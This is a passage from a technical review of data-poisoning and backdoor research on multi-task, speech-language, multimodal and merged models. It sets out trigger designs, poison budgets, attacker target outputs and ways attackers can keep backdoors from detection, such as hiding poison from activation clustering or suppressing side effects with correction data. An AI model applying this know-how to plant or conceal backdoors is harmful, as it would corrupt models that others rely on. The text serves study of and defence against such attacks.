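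The second version supports the idea that a trigger learned on one task can affect others. Abad and colleagues point out that an attacker who has no data for task A can use task B's data to plant a backdoor that affects A. But their attacker knows the model's weights and training data, fine-tunes the model himself and shares it online for others to download. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to one task's dataset has much less control.

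Their tests of fine-tuning as a defence also bear on the second prediction. More data helped, so there was some correction, but even when the defender had the whole dataset, the backdoor still worsened performance by 75%. Researchers have since experimented on speech models to study which parts of a network hold such a backdoor.

### Images that make many tasks fail at once

All of these attacks corrupt labels or add triggers. Altering the images can also make a model trained on them fail on ordinary inputs, even when every label is correct. *MTL-UE* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this for many tasks at once. Its purpose is to let people alter their photos before publishing them, so that a company that collects the photos without permission can't train a useful model on them.

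The alterations work by giving the network a shortcut. If every photo of a smiling person contains the same faint pattern, a network can learn to detect the pattern and ignore the mouth. It then fails on new photos, which don't contain the pattern. Yu and colleagues change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the patterns are hard to see.

This is harder with many tasks. CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, has 40 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations of labels. It has only 162,770 training photos, so the attacker can't use a separate pattern for each combination. One solution is to give each attribute its own patch of the photo, but with 40 attributes, each patch is only about eight pixels wide.

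MTL-UE instead learns how to blend the patterns. It learns an embedding, a block of numbers, for each possible answer to each task. One network turns the photo into features, and a second combines these features with the embeddings for the photo's labels to produce the alteration. The attacker trains the networks and embeddings using a stand-in for the model they expect the victim to train. One penalty keeps the embeddings for different answers to the same task far apart, and another keeps the embeddings for different tasks nearly at right angles to each other.

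The method can be combined with three existing ways of making harmful alterations. EM alters the photos to make the stand-in's loss as small as possible, so that a model seems to have nothing left to learn from them. TAP and SEP alter the photos so that the stand-in gives wrong answers, and SEP uses several saved versions of the stand-in.

| Average accuracy on CelebA, % | One joint model | Separate models |
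|---|---|---|
| Clean photos | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| Patterns in patches (AR) | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| EM alone | 75.7 | 89.9 |
| SEP alone | 84.3 | 89.9 |
| MTL-UE with EM | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| MTL-UE with TAP | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| MTL-UE with SEP | 58.7 | 76.4 |

The lowest scores are worse than they look because many of the attributes, such as baldness, are rare, and a model could score well above 50% by always giving the more common answer. The embeddings were essential to the attack. When Yu and colleagues removed them from the SEP version, the joint model's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 86.7%.

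In most rows of the table, the attacks harm the joint model more than the separate ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a shared encoder picks up similar shortcuts more easily when they appear in several tasks. The attacks may also fit joint models better because the stand-in is itself a joint model. This can't fully explain the gap, since the patch method uses no stand-in and still shows a gap of 11 points. MTL-UE with SEP showed no such gap on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks, where it reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels from about 75% to 33% in both joint and single-task models.

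The number of tasks also affects how well these methods work. On CelebA, most of the older methods grew stronger as Yu and colleagues added the first few tasks, then weakened as they added more. With all 40 tasks, several older methods had almost no effect on separate models. MTL-UE's effect on joint models stayed steady above ten tasks, while its effect on separate models was strongest at around 15.

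### When the alterations cover only some tasks

Since these attacks target every task, they don't show that poison spreads from one task to another. Yu and colleagues came closer to showing this in a smaller experiment on UTKFace, a set of 23,705 photos labelled by age group, race and gender. They altered the photos to carry shortcuts for only two of the three tasks. For the remaining task, they used the average of its embeddings, so the alteration did not directly indicate that task's label.

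The uncovered task still trains on altered photos, which could harm it even without sharing. Single-task models control for this because they train on the same photos for the uncovered task alone.

| Accuracy on the uncovered task, % | Joint model, clean | Joint model, altered | Single-task model, clean | Single-task model, altered | Extra loss in the joint model, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
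| Age | 60.3 | 52.6 | 60.5 | 57.1 | 4.3 |
| Race | 84.1 | 78.8 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 3.5 |
| Gender | 92.5 | 88.5 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 3.1 |

The extra loss of 3 to 4 points is the best estimate of how much harm came through sharing. It is between 5% and 8% of the damage to the joint model on the same task when the alterations covered all three tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared encoder learns a mixture of useful features and shortcuts. With about 4,700 test photos, the sampling error in each accuracy is below one point, and all three tasks moved in the same direction. Variation between training runs could still account for part of the difference.

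An attacker who controls only one task's dataset may achieve less than this. When Yu and colleagues altered 80% of the NYUv2 photos and left the rest clean, the model labelled 63.5% of pixels correctly, slightly more than the 60.8% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered photos were almost useless for training, but they didn't spoil what the model learned from the clean ones. If task B has its own unaltered photos, those photos would presumably protect the encoder in a similar way.

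### Task weighting, gradient conflicts and less sharing

Developers can choose how much weight to give each task, how to combine conflicting gradients and how many parameters to share. Any of these choices could change how far poison spreads. No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons one task's data in a deep network and compares how these choices affect the damage to the other tasks.

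Yu and colleagues compared ways of balancing tasks when every task was under attack. On CelebA, they tested equal weights and four alternatives. Uncertainty weighting gives less weight to tasks with higher estimated noise, and random weighting draws new weights during training. Aligned-MTL and FairGrad change how the tasks' gradients are combined, to reduce conflicts between them.

| Average accuracy of the joint model, % | Clean | MTL-UE with EM | MTL-UE with TAP | MTL-UE with SEP |
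|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 91.1 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 58.7 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 90.8 | 70.8 | 58.7 | 53.5 |
| Random weighting | 91.0 | 72.7 | 63.0 | 58.2 |
| Aligned-MTL | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.6 | 60.5 |
| FairGrad | 90.8 | 73.3 | 56.6 | 53.6 |

No method helped much. The largest improvement over equal weights was 4 points, out of about 32 lost to the attack, and in several cases the alternatives did worse. Sharing less of the network between tasks didn't help either. On NYUv2, Yu and colleagues tried a cross-stitch network, which keeps a separate network for each task and mixes their activations, and two other designs with more task-specific parts. Under MTL-UE with SEP, these three designs labelled 26% to 31% of pixels correctly, compared with 33% for the ordinary shared encoder.

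These results provide little evidence about spread between tasks, because the methods had no clean task to protect. We wouldn't expect shifting weight from one poisoned task to another to help. A network that shared nothing between tasks would still train on the altered photos.

Research on accidental label errors gives some idea of what weighting might do when only one task is bad. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* considers two linear tasks with the same inputs and the same correct parameters $\theta$, where only the second task has errors $\varepsilon_2$ in its labels. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) observes that more weight on the clean task reduces the noise. If one set of parameters serves both tasks and the weights are $c_1$ and $c_2$, least squares gives

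$$\hat\theta=\theta+\frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon_2$$

When the two tasks have equal weights, half of the second task's error ends up in the shared parameters, and this falls to a tenth when the first task is weighted 9 to 1 over the second. The formula also holds for deliberate errors, but the developer has to know which task to trust to set the weights.

Methods that set the weights automatically can give a task with wrong labels more weight when it should get less. Many of them, as He and colleagues explain, give more weight to tasks with a high loss, on the assumption that those tasks need more training. Wrong labels keep a task's loss high throughout training, so the bad task gains influence over the encoder. Sener and Koltun's method has a different weakness. It chooses weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, which favours tasks with small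 gradients, and noisy tasks often have small gradients. If B's gradient is $(1,0)$ and a noisy task's is $(0.2,0.1)$, the noisy task gets all the weight.

He and colleagues propose weighting tasks by excess risk, which is the gap between a task's current loss and the lowest loss it could reach. For example, suppose task A has noisy labels, a loss of 1.6 and a lowest possible loss of 1.5, while task B has a loss of 0.5 and could reach 0.1. Weighting tasks in proportion to loss would give A 76% of the total weight, but weighting them in proportion to excess risk would give it 20%. The lowest possible loss is unknown in practice, so they estimate the gap from gradient sizes, scaled by their past values. Their method did better than existing adaptive weighting methods when one or a few tasks had noisy labels. An attacker could probably defeat this method with false labels that follow a learnable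 rule, because the model can fit those labels and the lowest possible loss stays low.

*Instance-Level Task Parameters* (2021) gives every training example its own weight for each task, so the model can ignore a bad label without ignoring the whole task. In a test where 40% of the training images had false labels for body pose and shape, the method's surface error was 60% lower than the next best weighting method's. Surface error appears to measure the task with the false labels, so this is evidence that the method reduces damage to that task, not that it reduces the spread to other tasks.

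Methods that resolve gradient conflicts should limit some kinds of spread. When two tasks' gradients have a negative dot product, PCGrad, published in 2020, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example with two shared parameters, A's poisoned gradient $(-0.6,0.8)$ becomes $(0,0.8)$ and B's gradient $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.64,0.48)$. The joint step then lowers B's loss by 0.064 instead of 0.04. With clean data the decrease is 0.16, because A's clean gradient also lowers B's loss, and PCGrad can't restore that contribution.

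A backdoor would probably pass through PCGrad unchanged. In the example with the trigger, A's gradient is $(0.6,0.8,0.5)$ and B's is $(1,0,0)$. Their dot product is positive, so PCGrad changes neither gradient, and the third parameter moves as before.

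## Freezing and swapping components to locate the poison

Success rates can show that a network has a backdoor, but not which part holds it. The location matters because poison can spread between tasks only through parts that the tasks share. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (2025), Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues took apart a language model that accepts recordings as input to try to locate the backdoor. This appears to be the most detailed experiment of its kind. They posted the paper in October 2025 and later revised it as *Where Do Backdoors Live?*. The revision uses different poison budgets and reports weaker emotion backdoors, so some figures below come in two versions.

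### A speech model with four backdoors

The model has three components. An audio encoder, WavLM Large, turns a recording into features. A connector, a three-layer convolutional network, converts the features into the kind of vectors that a language model uses for words. The language model, TinyLlama, receives these vectors and a written instruction, then writes the answer. Every task uses all three components. Training adjusts the connector, the top 15 of the encoder's 24 layers, and the language model's adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

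The trigger is a 220-millisecond typewriter click, about as loud as the speech. Fortier and colleagues used it to plant four backdoors, each in a separate training run. Depending on the backdoor, the click is meant to make the model transcribe any recording as "This is a malicious sentence." or classify any speaker as angry, female or 25 years old. In the revised version of the paper, the attacker controls 5% of the training recordings for transcription and 7.5% for each of the other tasks. The first version used 5% for transcription and gender, 8.3% for emotion and 10% for age.

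The first version reports that when the whole pipeline was trained on poisoned data, attack success rates were 99.2% on transcription, 99.3% on emotion, 94.4% on gender and 94.2% on age. Performance on clean recordings stayed about the same, except that gender accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.0%. Three other encoders were just as easy to poison on emotion and slightly harder on transcription, where success ranged from 91% to 94%.

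One click at a random point was enough for the attack to work on emotion, gender and age. On transcription, one click or three in a row had no effect, and the attack worked only when the clicks continued through the whole recording. This is probably because an emotion label is a single judgement about the recording, whereas a transcript follows the sound from moment to moment, so the model can still recognise the real words in any stretch without clicks.

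### Three ways to mix clean and poisoned components

To see what each component contributes, Fortier and colleagues combined clean and poisoned components in three ways, using the transcription and emotion backdoors. First, they froze one component from a clean model and trained the other two on poisoned data. Second, they trained one component on poisoned data while the other two stayed clean and frozen. Third, they froze one component from the fully poisoned model and trained the rest on clean data. The table gives the results of the first setup.

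| Attack success rate, % | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All components trained on poisoned data | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Encoder clean and frozen, rest trained on poisoned data | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| Connector clean and frozen, rest trained on poisoned data | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Adapters clean and frozen, rest trained on poisoned data | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | 95.9 | 100.0 |
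| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | 59.0 | 95.9 |
| Only the adapters trained on poisoned data | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| Poisoned encoder, rest trained on clean data | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| Poisoned connector, rest trained on clean data | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Poisoned adapters, rest trained on clean data | 0.0 | 17.2 |

No single component is necessary for the backdoor, since the attack still worked at least 91% of the time whichever one stayed clean. Success was lowest with a clean encoder, but the gaps are too small to rank the components. Clean emotion accuracy varied between 46% and 71% across these models, so training runs clearly differ a good deal by chance. (For emotion with a frozen connector, the paper's text also gives 92.6% where its table has 95.9%.)

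Only the encoder could learn both backdoors well by itself, reaching 95.9% on transcription and 90.1% on emotion in the revised version. The adapters did worst, probably because a clean encoder and connector pass on almost no trace of the click. They still learned something, because they wrongly answered "angry" more often than a clean model, which does so only about 14% of the time.

When the rest of the pipeline trained on clean data, the poisoned connector and adapters lost almost all their effect. The poisoned encoder kept the emotion backdoor but lost the transcription backdoor completely. The pattern was the same in the revised version, but the effect on emotion was 63.5% instead of 99.9%. That is a large change for a result about persistence, and the lower figure is safer to rely on.

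The encoder carried the transcription backdoor alone at 95.9% but failed completely in a clean pipeline because the two tests used different encoders. The successful one was trained on poisoned data against a fixed connector and fixed adapters, so it could learn exactly which features made those two components output the attacker's sentence. The other came from the fully poisoned model, where the connector and adapters had adapted along with it, and was then combined with a connector and adapters that had never been trained on the sentence.

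### Why a clean pipeline still answered "angry"

How much a backdoor changed the encoder's features doesn't explain whether it survived. The transcription backdoor changed them most, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 against 0.77 to 0.87 for the other three, yet it was the one that disappeared.

The later components' training on clean data probably matters more. "Angry" is an ordinary label in the emotion dataset, so clean training teaches the connector and adapters to answer "angry" whenever the features resemble those of angry speech. If the poisoned encoder gives triggered recordings such features, the later components will answer "angry" even though they were trained only on clean data. Even a small shift in the features could be enough. The attacker's sentence, however, appears nowhere in the transcription dataset, so clean training doesn't teach the later components to write it, however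 unusual the features are.

Suppose one feature measures anger, and the later components answer "angry" when it exceeds 1. If the encoder adds 1.5 to this feature whenever a recording contains a click, those components will label calm speakers angry, and training them on clean data will not reveal the mistake. If the encoder instead adds 5 to a feature that is always zero in clean recordings, the shift is larger, but the later components have not learned to respond to it.

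The example resembles the linear model in which the trigger became part of a feature that every task used. If the same thing happened here, the click would also affect any clean task that relied on the anger feature, such as spotting dissatisfied customers, but not tasks that didn't use that feature.

The experiment can't separate this explanation from others, because the two backdoors also differ in their datasets, poison budgets and number of clicks. A transcription attack whose target consisted of common words from the dataset would be a better test. Such an attack might survive a clean pipeline, so the 0% doesn't show that transcription is generally safe.

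### Retraining the encoder

The first version also tested whether retraining the encoder itself on the original data, without the poison, removes the emotion backdoor. Retraining the top 15 layers left the attack success rate at 95.4%, while retraining all 24 reduced it to 19.1%. Clean accuracy was 69% in both cases.

The first of these results fits the prediction that more clean training does little to remove a backdoor. The drop after full retraining is more surprising, since the poison had changed only the top 15 layers. Retraining the lower layers may have changed their outputs so that the upper layers no longer responded to the click, which would have removed the backdoor as a side effect. The drop may also have happened because full retraining changes more weights. With one reported run per setting, it's hard to tell.

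Retraining on a different emotion dataset removed the backdoor whether Fortier and colleagues updated 15 layers or all of them. But it also reduced accuracy on the original dataset to between 21% and 23%, not far above the 17% expected from random guessing among six emotions. The model may have lost the backdoor along with most of its ability to do the original task. On the new dataset, the attack no longer worked and the model's accuracy was 45% to 57%, about the same as that of a model trained on that dataset from the start.

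### How speaker gender hid the poison

If the encoder holds the backdoor, a developer might use its features to look for poisoned recordings. Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, collects a network's internal activations for training examples that share a label and sorts them into two groups. The network associates poisoned examples with the label because of the trigger and clean ones because of their content, so they should form separate groups. The developer can then inspect or delete the suspicious group.

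This failed on the speech model. The two clusters divided the recordings by the speaker's gender, and the poisoned ones were mixed in with the rest.

The arithmetic of clustering shows how this can happen. A common method, k-means, picks the split that most reduces the squared distances between the points and the centres of their groups. Splitting $n$ points into shares $p$ and $1-p$, with centres a distance $d$ apart, reduces the total by

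$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,d^2$$

Suppose 1,000 recordings are labeled "angry", half of them are of women, and 300 are poisoned, evenly across men and women. The features of men and women are 6 units apart, and those of poisoned and clean recordings are 4 units apart in an unrelated direction. Splitting by gender reduces the total by $1000\times0.25\times36=9{,}000$, while splitting by poison reduces it by $1000\times0.21\times16=3{,}360$. The algorithm therefore splits by gender. Both groups then contain 30% poison, and neither group's size is suspicious.

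With four clusters, the algorithm can split the recordings by both gender and poison, and Fortier and colleagues found that this did isolate the poisoned recordings. But they knew which recordings were poisoned, and a defender who didn't would have no reason to choose four clusters. Trying many numbers of clusters wouldn't solve the problem, because accents, ages and recording conditions could also form small groups, and the defender would still have to work out which group was poisoned.

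Clean tasks can help an attacker in this way even if no harm spreads to them. An encoder that serves gender, age and emotion tasks needs strong features for all three, and those features can hide the trigger's effect. Training on several tasks may not be the only cause, though. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) show that encoders trained for transcription retain enough information about the speaker for a particular person's voice to act as a trigger. Their backdoor was more selective if they had first trained the encoder to identify speakers as well as transcribe speech, so adding a harmless task can also make a trigger easier to learn.

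### The missing test between tasks

In the speech experiments, Fortier and colleagues use "propagation" to mean that a backdoor passes from one component to the next. They attacked each task in its own run and checked the attack's success on that task, so the experiments don't measure whether poison in one task harms another. The other tasks were supposed to behave normally, but the results don't show whether the emotion backdoor also changes the model's guess at a speaker's age when the click is present.

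The test would need no new training. A researcher could take the model with the emotion backdoor and compare its age and gender predictions on recordings with and without the click. Finding no effect would be hard to interpret, however, because the emotion recordings also have age and gender labels, and training on these may have taught the model to ignore the click on those tasks.

The component results show that a shared encoder can preserve a backdoor while everything after it trains on clean data. For the backdoor to spread to another task, it must survive in the encoder, and the new task must respond to the features that the trigger changes.

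### From text to images

A language model that accepts images or sound as well as text has another shared part, the space in which it represents all its inputs. In *Under the Skin* (October 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether an image can activate a backdoor that an attacker planted using only text.

In many such models, an encoder and a connector turn an image into vectors like those that represent words. The language model processes the image and word vectors in one sequence. Suppose poisoned text has taught the language model to answer "Stupid" whenever the word "OpenAI" appears. The vector for "OpenAI" activates the backdoor, so an image that produces the same vector should have the same effect, even though nobody poisoned the image encoder.

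Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 14 models on poisoned text, with four target behaviours and four kinds of trigger. They gave the models harmless questions with a black image, and changed 10% of the vectors representing the image so that they carried the trigger. The table shows results for half of the models, chosen here to cover the range, with one kind of trigger and a backdoor that makes the model refuse to answer.

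| Refusals with a black image, % | No trigger | Trigger in the image | Trigger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 5.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (3B) | 2.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| InternVL-3 (14B) | 16.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | 6.5 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (7B) | 2.5 | 23.5 | 99.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | 3.5 | 4.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 10.0 | 9.5 | 98.0 |

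The backdoor can clearly transfer from text to images, but how well it transfers varies greatly, even between closely related models. For some other backdoors, the image trigger made the behaviour rarer. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of "up to 330%", is the best single case. It comes from a ratio of the image trigger's effect to the text trigger's, which becomes large when the text trigger barely works.

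Llama-3.2 was the only model that processed images through separate cross-attention layers instead of placing image vectors among the words. With black images, the image trigger changed Llama-3.2's success rates by at most 3.5 percentage points across all 16 backdoors. This fits the proposed mechanism, but results from one model aren't enough to establish that the separate layers were the reason.

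The figures in the table appear to come from placing the trigger's vector directly among the image's vectors. A real attacker has to find pixels that produce that vector, which is harder. The team searched for suitable changes to 100 photographs on each of eight poisoned models. The search succeeded on all 100 for one model, on 83 and 48 for two others, on 4 each for another two, and on none for the remaining three. Gemma-3's refusal backdoor, which worked every time in the table, was one of the two with only 4 successes.

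Poison may also affect image inputs without any crafted trigger. In Qwen-2.5-VL (3B), one negative-sentiment backdoor appeared in 3.5% of answers to harmless questions without an image, and in 78.1% when a plain black image was added. This may be the paper's most important result on spread, since it required no action from an attacker after training. But a black image is a strange input, and an unpoisoned model might also react badly to it. Testing an unpoisoned model would show how much of the increase is due to the poison.

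Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, poisoned only the connector. Fifty versions of a single image made up 10% of its fine-tuning examples. They then adjusted other inputs until their features matched those of the poisoned image. In PandaGPT, whose connector handles images, sound and text, the adjusted inputs produced the attacker's sentence 99.2% of the time with sound and 99.4% with text.

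However, optimizing the inputs directly against a clean connector already succeeded 98.5% of the time with sound and 99.2% with text. The poison therefore added less than one percentage point in either case. It added 18 points for images, but there the backdoor didn't have to cross to another kind of input. The poisoned connector does offer the attacker a practical advantage, because one fixed set of features serves as the goal for every later input and the attacker can prepare those inputs offline. (The text attack altered the vectors that represent the text, not the words themselves, so it isn't something a user could type.)

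In tests on the kind of input used for the poisoning, ordinary inputs never produced the attacker's sentence. The features of images, sounds and text stay partly separate even in a shared space. Before optimization, the other kinds of input had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to 0.47 with the poisoned examples, and the attack had to raise this to at least 0.95.

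## Poison carried over when a trained model is reused or merged

Poison can also spread between tasks that nobody trains together, through a reused encoder or a merged model. In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig described weight poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor in a pretrained language model, and the backdoor still works after a user fine-tunes the model on clean data. Jia, Liu and Gong followed with BadEncoder, which makes an image encoder give every image with the trigger almost the same features as a picture of the attacker's choice, such as a truck. A classifier that a user later builds on this encoder will label those images as trucks. In both attacks, the attacker decides in advance which later tasks to harm.

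### A film-review backdoor on other tasks

Zhang and colleagues studied how a backdoor affects later tasks that the attacker didn't plan for. They gave four small language models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5, with 110 to 220 million parameters) a head for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In 1% of the training reviews, they replaced the first word with a trigger such as "Trump" and set the label to the attacker's target, then trained each whole model on the data. With "Trump" as the trigger, the backdoor worked on at least 99.96% of test reviews, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about 1.1 points of an unpoisoned model's.

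Next they discarded the sentiment head, froze the encoder and trained a new head on clean data for an unrelated task. One task was sorting short descriptions from DBPedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, into 14 categories such as Company, Film and Animal.

In one case, the backdoor's target was "negative" and the encoder was BERT. Without the trigger, the new classifier labelled 6.09% of the DBPedia texts "Animal". With the trigger, it labelled 99.88% of them "Animal", and nearly all the rest (0.11%) "Company", which had a clean share of 3.98%. The divergence between the two sets of shares is

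$$0.9988\,\log\frac{0.9988}{0.0609}+0.0011\,\log\frac{0.0011}{0.0398}\approx 2.794-0.004=2.79$$

This matches the figure that Zhang and colleagues report. If every single text had become an "Animal", the divergence would have been 2.80.

The other models and the other target label gave more varied results:

| Divergence on DBPedia, trigger "Trump" | BERT | BART | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
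| Target "positive" | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.59 | 0.35 |
| Target "negative" | 2.79 | 1.68 | 2.63 | 3.80 |

Zhang and colleagues call these side effects pervasive, and they are for most combinations. But BART with the target "positive" showed hardly any, with a divergence below 0.1 on eight of ten further tasks, even though its backdoor worked almost perfectly on film reviews. A backdoor's strength on its own task is therefore a poor guide to how far it spreads. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why "negative" spread so much further than "positive" in BART and T5.

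### Why the answers collapse onto one label

The sentiment head has to give the same answer to every triggered review, whatever the review is about. Training can achieve this most easily by making the encoder produce similar features for all of them. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions and found that triggered and clean texts formed clearly separate clusters. A new head that receives nearly the same features for every triggered text will give nearly the same answer each time, and its own training data contain nothing that would correct this behavior.

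Which answer it gives is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a backdoor in a news classifier, where the target was one of four topics. With BERT and the trigger "Trump", the DBPedia head then gave these answers:

| Target topic in the news task | Label given to triggered DBPedia texts | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Company | 100.00 |
| Sports | Athlete | 99.99 |
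| World | Office Holder | 99.94 |
| Sci/Tech | Animal | 98.87 |

They see a connection in meaning for the first two rows but none for the others, and conclude that similar meanings can't be the root cause. That seems too quick, since a lot of world news is about politicians, and "World" led to "Office Holder" in all four language models. The word "Trump" can't be the reason, because it also led to "Company" and "Athlete". More plausibly, the DBPedia head learned to recognize politicians partly from features that the news task had used for world news, much as a clean speech model might learn to recognize anger from features that a poisoned encoder attaches to a click. When the tasks have less in common, as with film reviews and DBPedia, the features activated by the trigger probably match some category more or less by chance.

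The attacker doesn't need a target label. In another test, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data by labeling triggered news stories with random wrong topics. Accuracy on triggered stories fell to 2.1%. Random guessing among the four topics would be right 25% of the time, so the model must still have recognized the correct topic to avoid it. But a new sentiment head on the same encoder put 99.3% of triggered film reviews into one class, compared with 51.8% of clean ones. The trigger apparently left information about topics intact but disrupted what the sentiment head relied on.

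### Limits of the frozen-encoder tests

All of these experiments trained only the new head on the new task. None of the appendices tests full fine-tuning, which would also update the encoder. Zhang and colleagues justify freezing the encoder by saying that users have limited memory and computing time, but many users have enough of both to retrain a model of 110 million parameters. Retraining would move the encoder away from its poisoned state and might weaken the effect, but it might also leave much of the effect in place, as some of the retraining did with the poisoned speech encoder.

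A user would have a good reason to retrain, because some of the frozen encoders were bad at the new task. The DBPedia test set has equally many texts from each category, so a perfect classifier would give each label 7.14% of the time. On clean texts, the BERT classifier from the "Animal" example chose "Album" 17.44% of the time and "Office Holder" 13.59%. From the surplus labels alone, it must have been wrong on at least 20% of clean texts. (Poor heads don't explain the collapse, however. GPT-2's clean answers were spread almost evenly, and it labelled 99.40% of triggered texts "Animal".)

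The appendices extend this result. The effect appeared whether the trigger was at the start, middle or end of a text. It also appeared in two models with more than a billion parameters, though it was negligible on some of their tasks. Zhang and colleagues also backdoored an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and gave it a new head for reading house numbers. With the trigger, the network classified 42.9% of the house numbers as one particular digit, compared with 4.2% without it. This is a large shift, but far from the near-total collapse in the text models.

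They also tried a defence called RECIPE, which continues the encoder's pretraining to remove backdoors. The divergences on three later tasks, which had been between 0.60 and 1.06, fell below 0.10. However, accuracy on the original news task fell from 92.07% to 26.53%, hardly better than guessing, and they conclude that the defence removes the side effects but makes the model less useful. If they tested the cleaned encoder with its old head, accuracy may have dropped partly because the head no longer fitted the features. An encoder that has lost most of its information would also give low divergences, so the test is weak evidence about whether a user could remove the backdoor and keep a working model.

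### Correct labels on triggered texts

Zhang and colleagues then took the attacker's side and tried to stop the backdoor from spreading. They trained the backdoor task jointly with four correction tasks, each with its own head. In the data for the correction tasks, they replaced the first word of every text with the trigger but kept the correct label. The attacker minimizes

$$\alpha L_b+\frac{1-\alpha}{4}\sum_{c=1}^{4}L_c$$

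where $L_b$ is the loss on the backdoor task and $L_c$ the loss on correction task $c$. With $\alpha=0.4$, the backdoor task has 40% of the weight and each correction task has 15%.

Unlike ordinary clean data, the correction data contain the trigger, so the other tasks' gradients counteract any damage the trigger does to the features. The encoder has to keep the information those tasks need while still marking triggered texts in a way the sentiment head can use.

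Zhang and colleagues tested the result on ten tasks that weren't among the four, using four models and two target labels, for a total of 80 combinations. Without the correction data, 49 combinations had a divergence above 0.5. Adding it raised the number with a divergence below 0.1 from 16 to 72. The backdoor still worked on at least 99.5% of triggered film reviews. Clean accuracy on the reviews fell by less than one point in most models, but by 2.1 and 4.4 points in GPT-2.

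The correction has drawbacks for the attacker. In these experiments the attacker poisoned 10% of the sentiment data instead of 1%. With the correction tasks in place, the backdoor failed when 3% of the data was poisoned and needed about 5% to work. The correction was also less effective when the original task had four labels. For the news backdoor, 44 of 160 combinations stayed above 0.1, and a few got worse.

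The correction may also have weakened the backdoor on tasks that the attacker did want to affect. When a user trained a new head for a different sentiment dataset, the attack success rate was between 62% and 96%, compared with about 50% for a head that ignored the trigger. On a second news dataset, the rate was between 31% and 96%, compared with about 25% for a head that ignored the trigger. Zhang and colleagues don't report these figures for models without the correction, so it's unclear how much the correction reduced them.

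Examples from other tasks can confine a backdoor, and even four tasks provide protection that carries over to new ones. This defense is difficult to apply because a defender doesn't normally know the trigger, but ordinary data may sometimes have the same effect. "Trump" appears in many news stories, so the training data for a joint model of film reviews and news would include many correctly labeled examples containing the word. Ordinary data wouldn't help against a trigger that never occurs naturally. A backdoor with a common trigger might therefore spread less in joint training than when the tasks are learned one after the other, though Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two.

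A user will probably notice that something is wrong if a classifier labels every text beginning with "Trump" as an animal, but an attacker can avoid this by confining the backdoor to film reviews. *Backdoor Complications* (2026), a follow-up on three language models and 15 datasets, finds similar collapses when the attacker backdoors several tasks at once, and suppresses them with the same kind of auxiliary data. Normal behaviour on unrelated tasks is therefore weak evidence that a downloaded encoder is clean.

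The attacker in these experiments publishes the encoder and controls all of its training. Someone who can only add poisoned examples to one task's dataset can't carry out these attacks.

### Merging as addition

Model merging adds up the changes that separate contributors made to one pretrained model by fine-tuning it on their own tasks. Researchers call these changes task vectors. If $\theta_{pre}$ holds the pretrained weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, then

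$$\Delta\theta_t=\theta_t-\theta_{pre},\qquad \theta_{merged}=\theta_{pre}+\lambda\sum_t\Delta\theta_t$$

The number $\lambda$ scales the changes. The developer needs only the finished weights, so contributors don't have to share their data, but the developer also can't inspect it.

*Backdoor Vectors* treats a backdoor as a vector, the difference in weights between a backdoored model and a clean one for the same task. Adding more of this vector to a clean model steeply raises the attack success rate while clean accuracy stays stable. Merging multiplies the backdoor vector by the scaling factor $\lambda$, along with the rest of the model's task vector, so a backdoor that works perfectly in the poisoned model alone may be too weak to work after merging.

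The experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written class names. The attacker contributed one backdoored model for either CIFAR100 or ImageNet100, two image datasets with 100 classes each. The developer merged it with five clean models at $\lambda=0.2$. The clean models did the same task as the attacker's model in one version of the experiment, and recognized cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets in the other.

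A plain trigger was a fixed patch covering 1% of the image. An optimized trigger was a patch of the same size that the attacker designed to fool the pretrained model, which anyone can download.

An invented example shows what to expect if the contributions simply add up. Suppose that, on a triggered image, the attacker's task vector raises the target label's score by 3 relative to the correct label's. Each clean vector for the same task lowers it by 1, because it supports the correct label. Vectors for other tasks have no effect. The pretrained model contributes $-1$ with the plain trigger, since it already recognizes many images, and $+0.3$ with the optimized one, which fools it slightly. With five clean models for the same task, the plain trigger's margin is

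$$-1+0.2\,(3-5)=-1.4$$

and the attack fails. The table compares such margins with the measured success rates:

| Trigger and clean models | Invented margin | CIFAR100, % | ImageNet100, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, same task | −1.4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Plain, other tasks | −0.4 | 2.04 | 0.67 |
| Optimized, same task | −0.1 | 34.94 | 96.95 |
| Optimized, other tasks | 0.9 | 99.92 | 99.89 |

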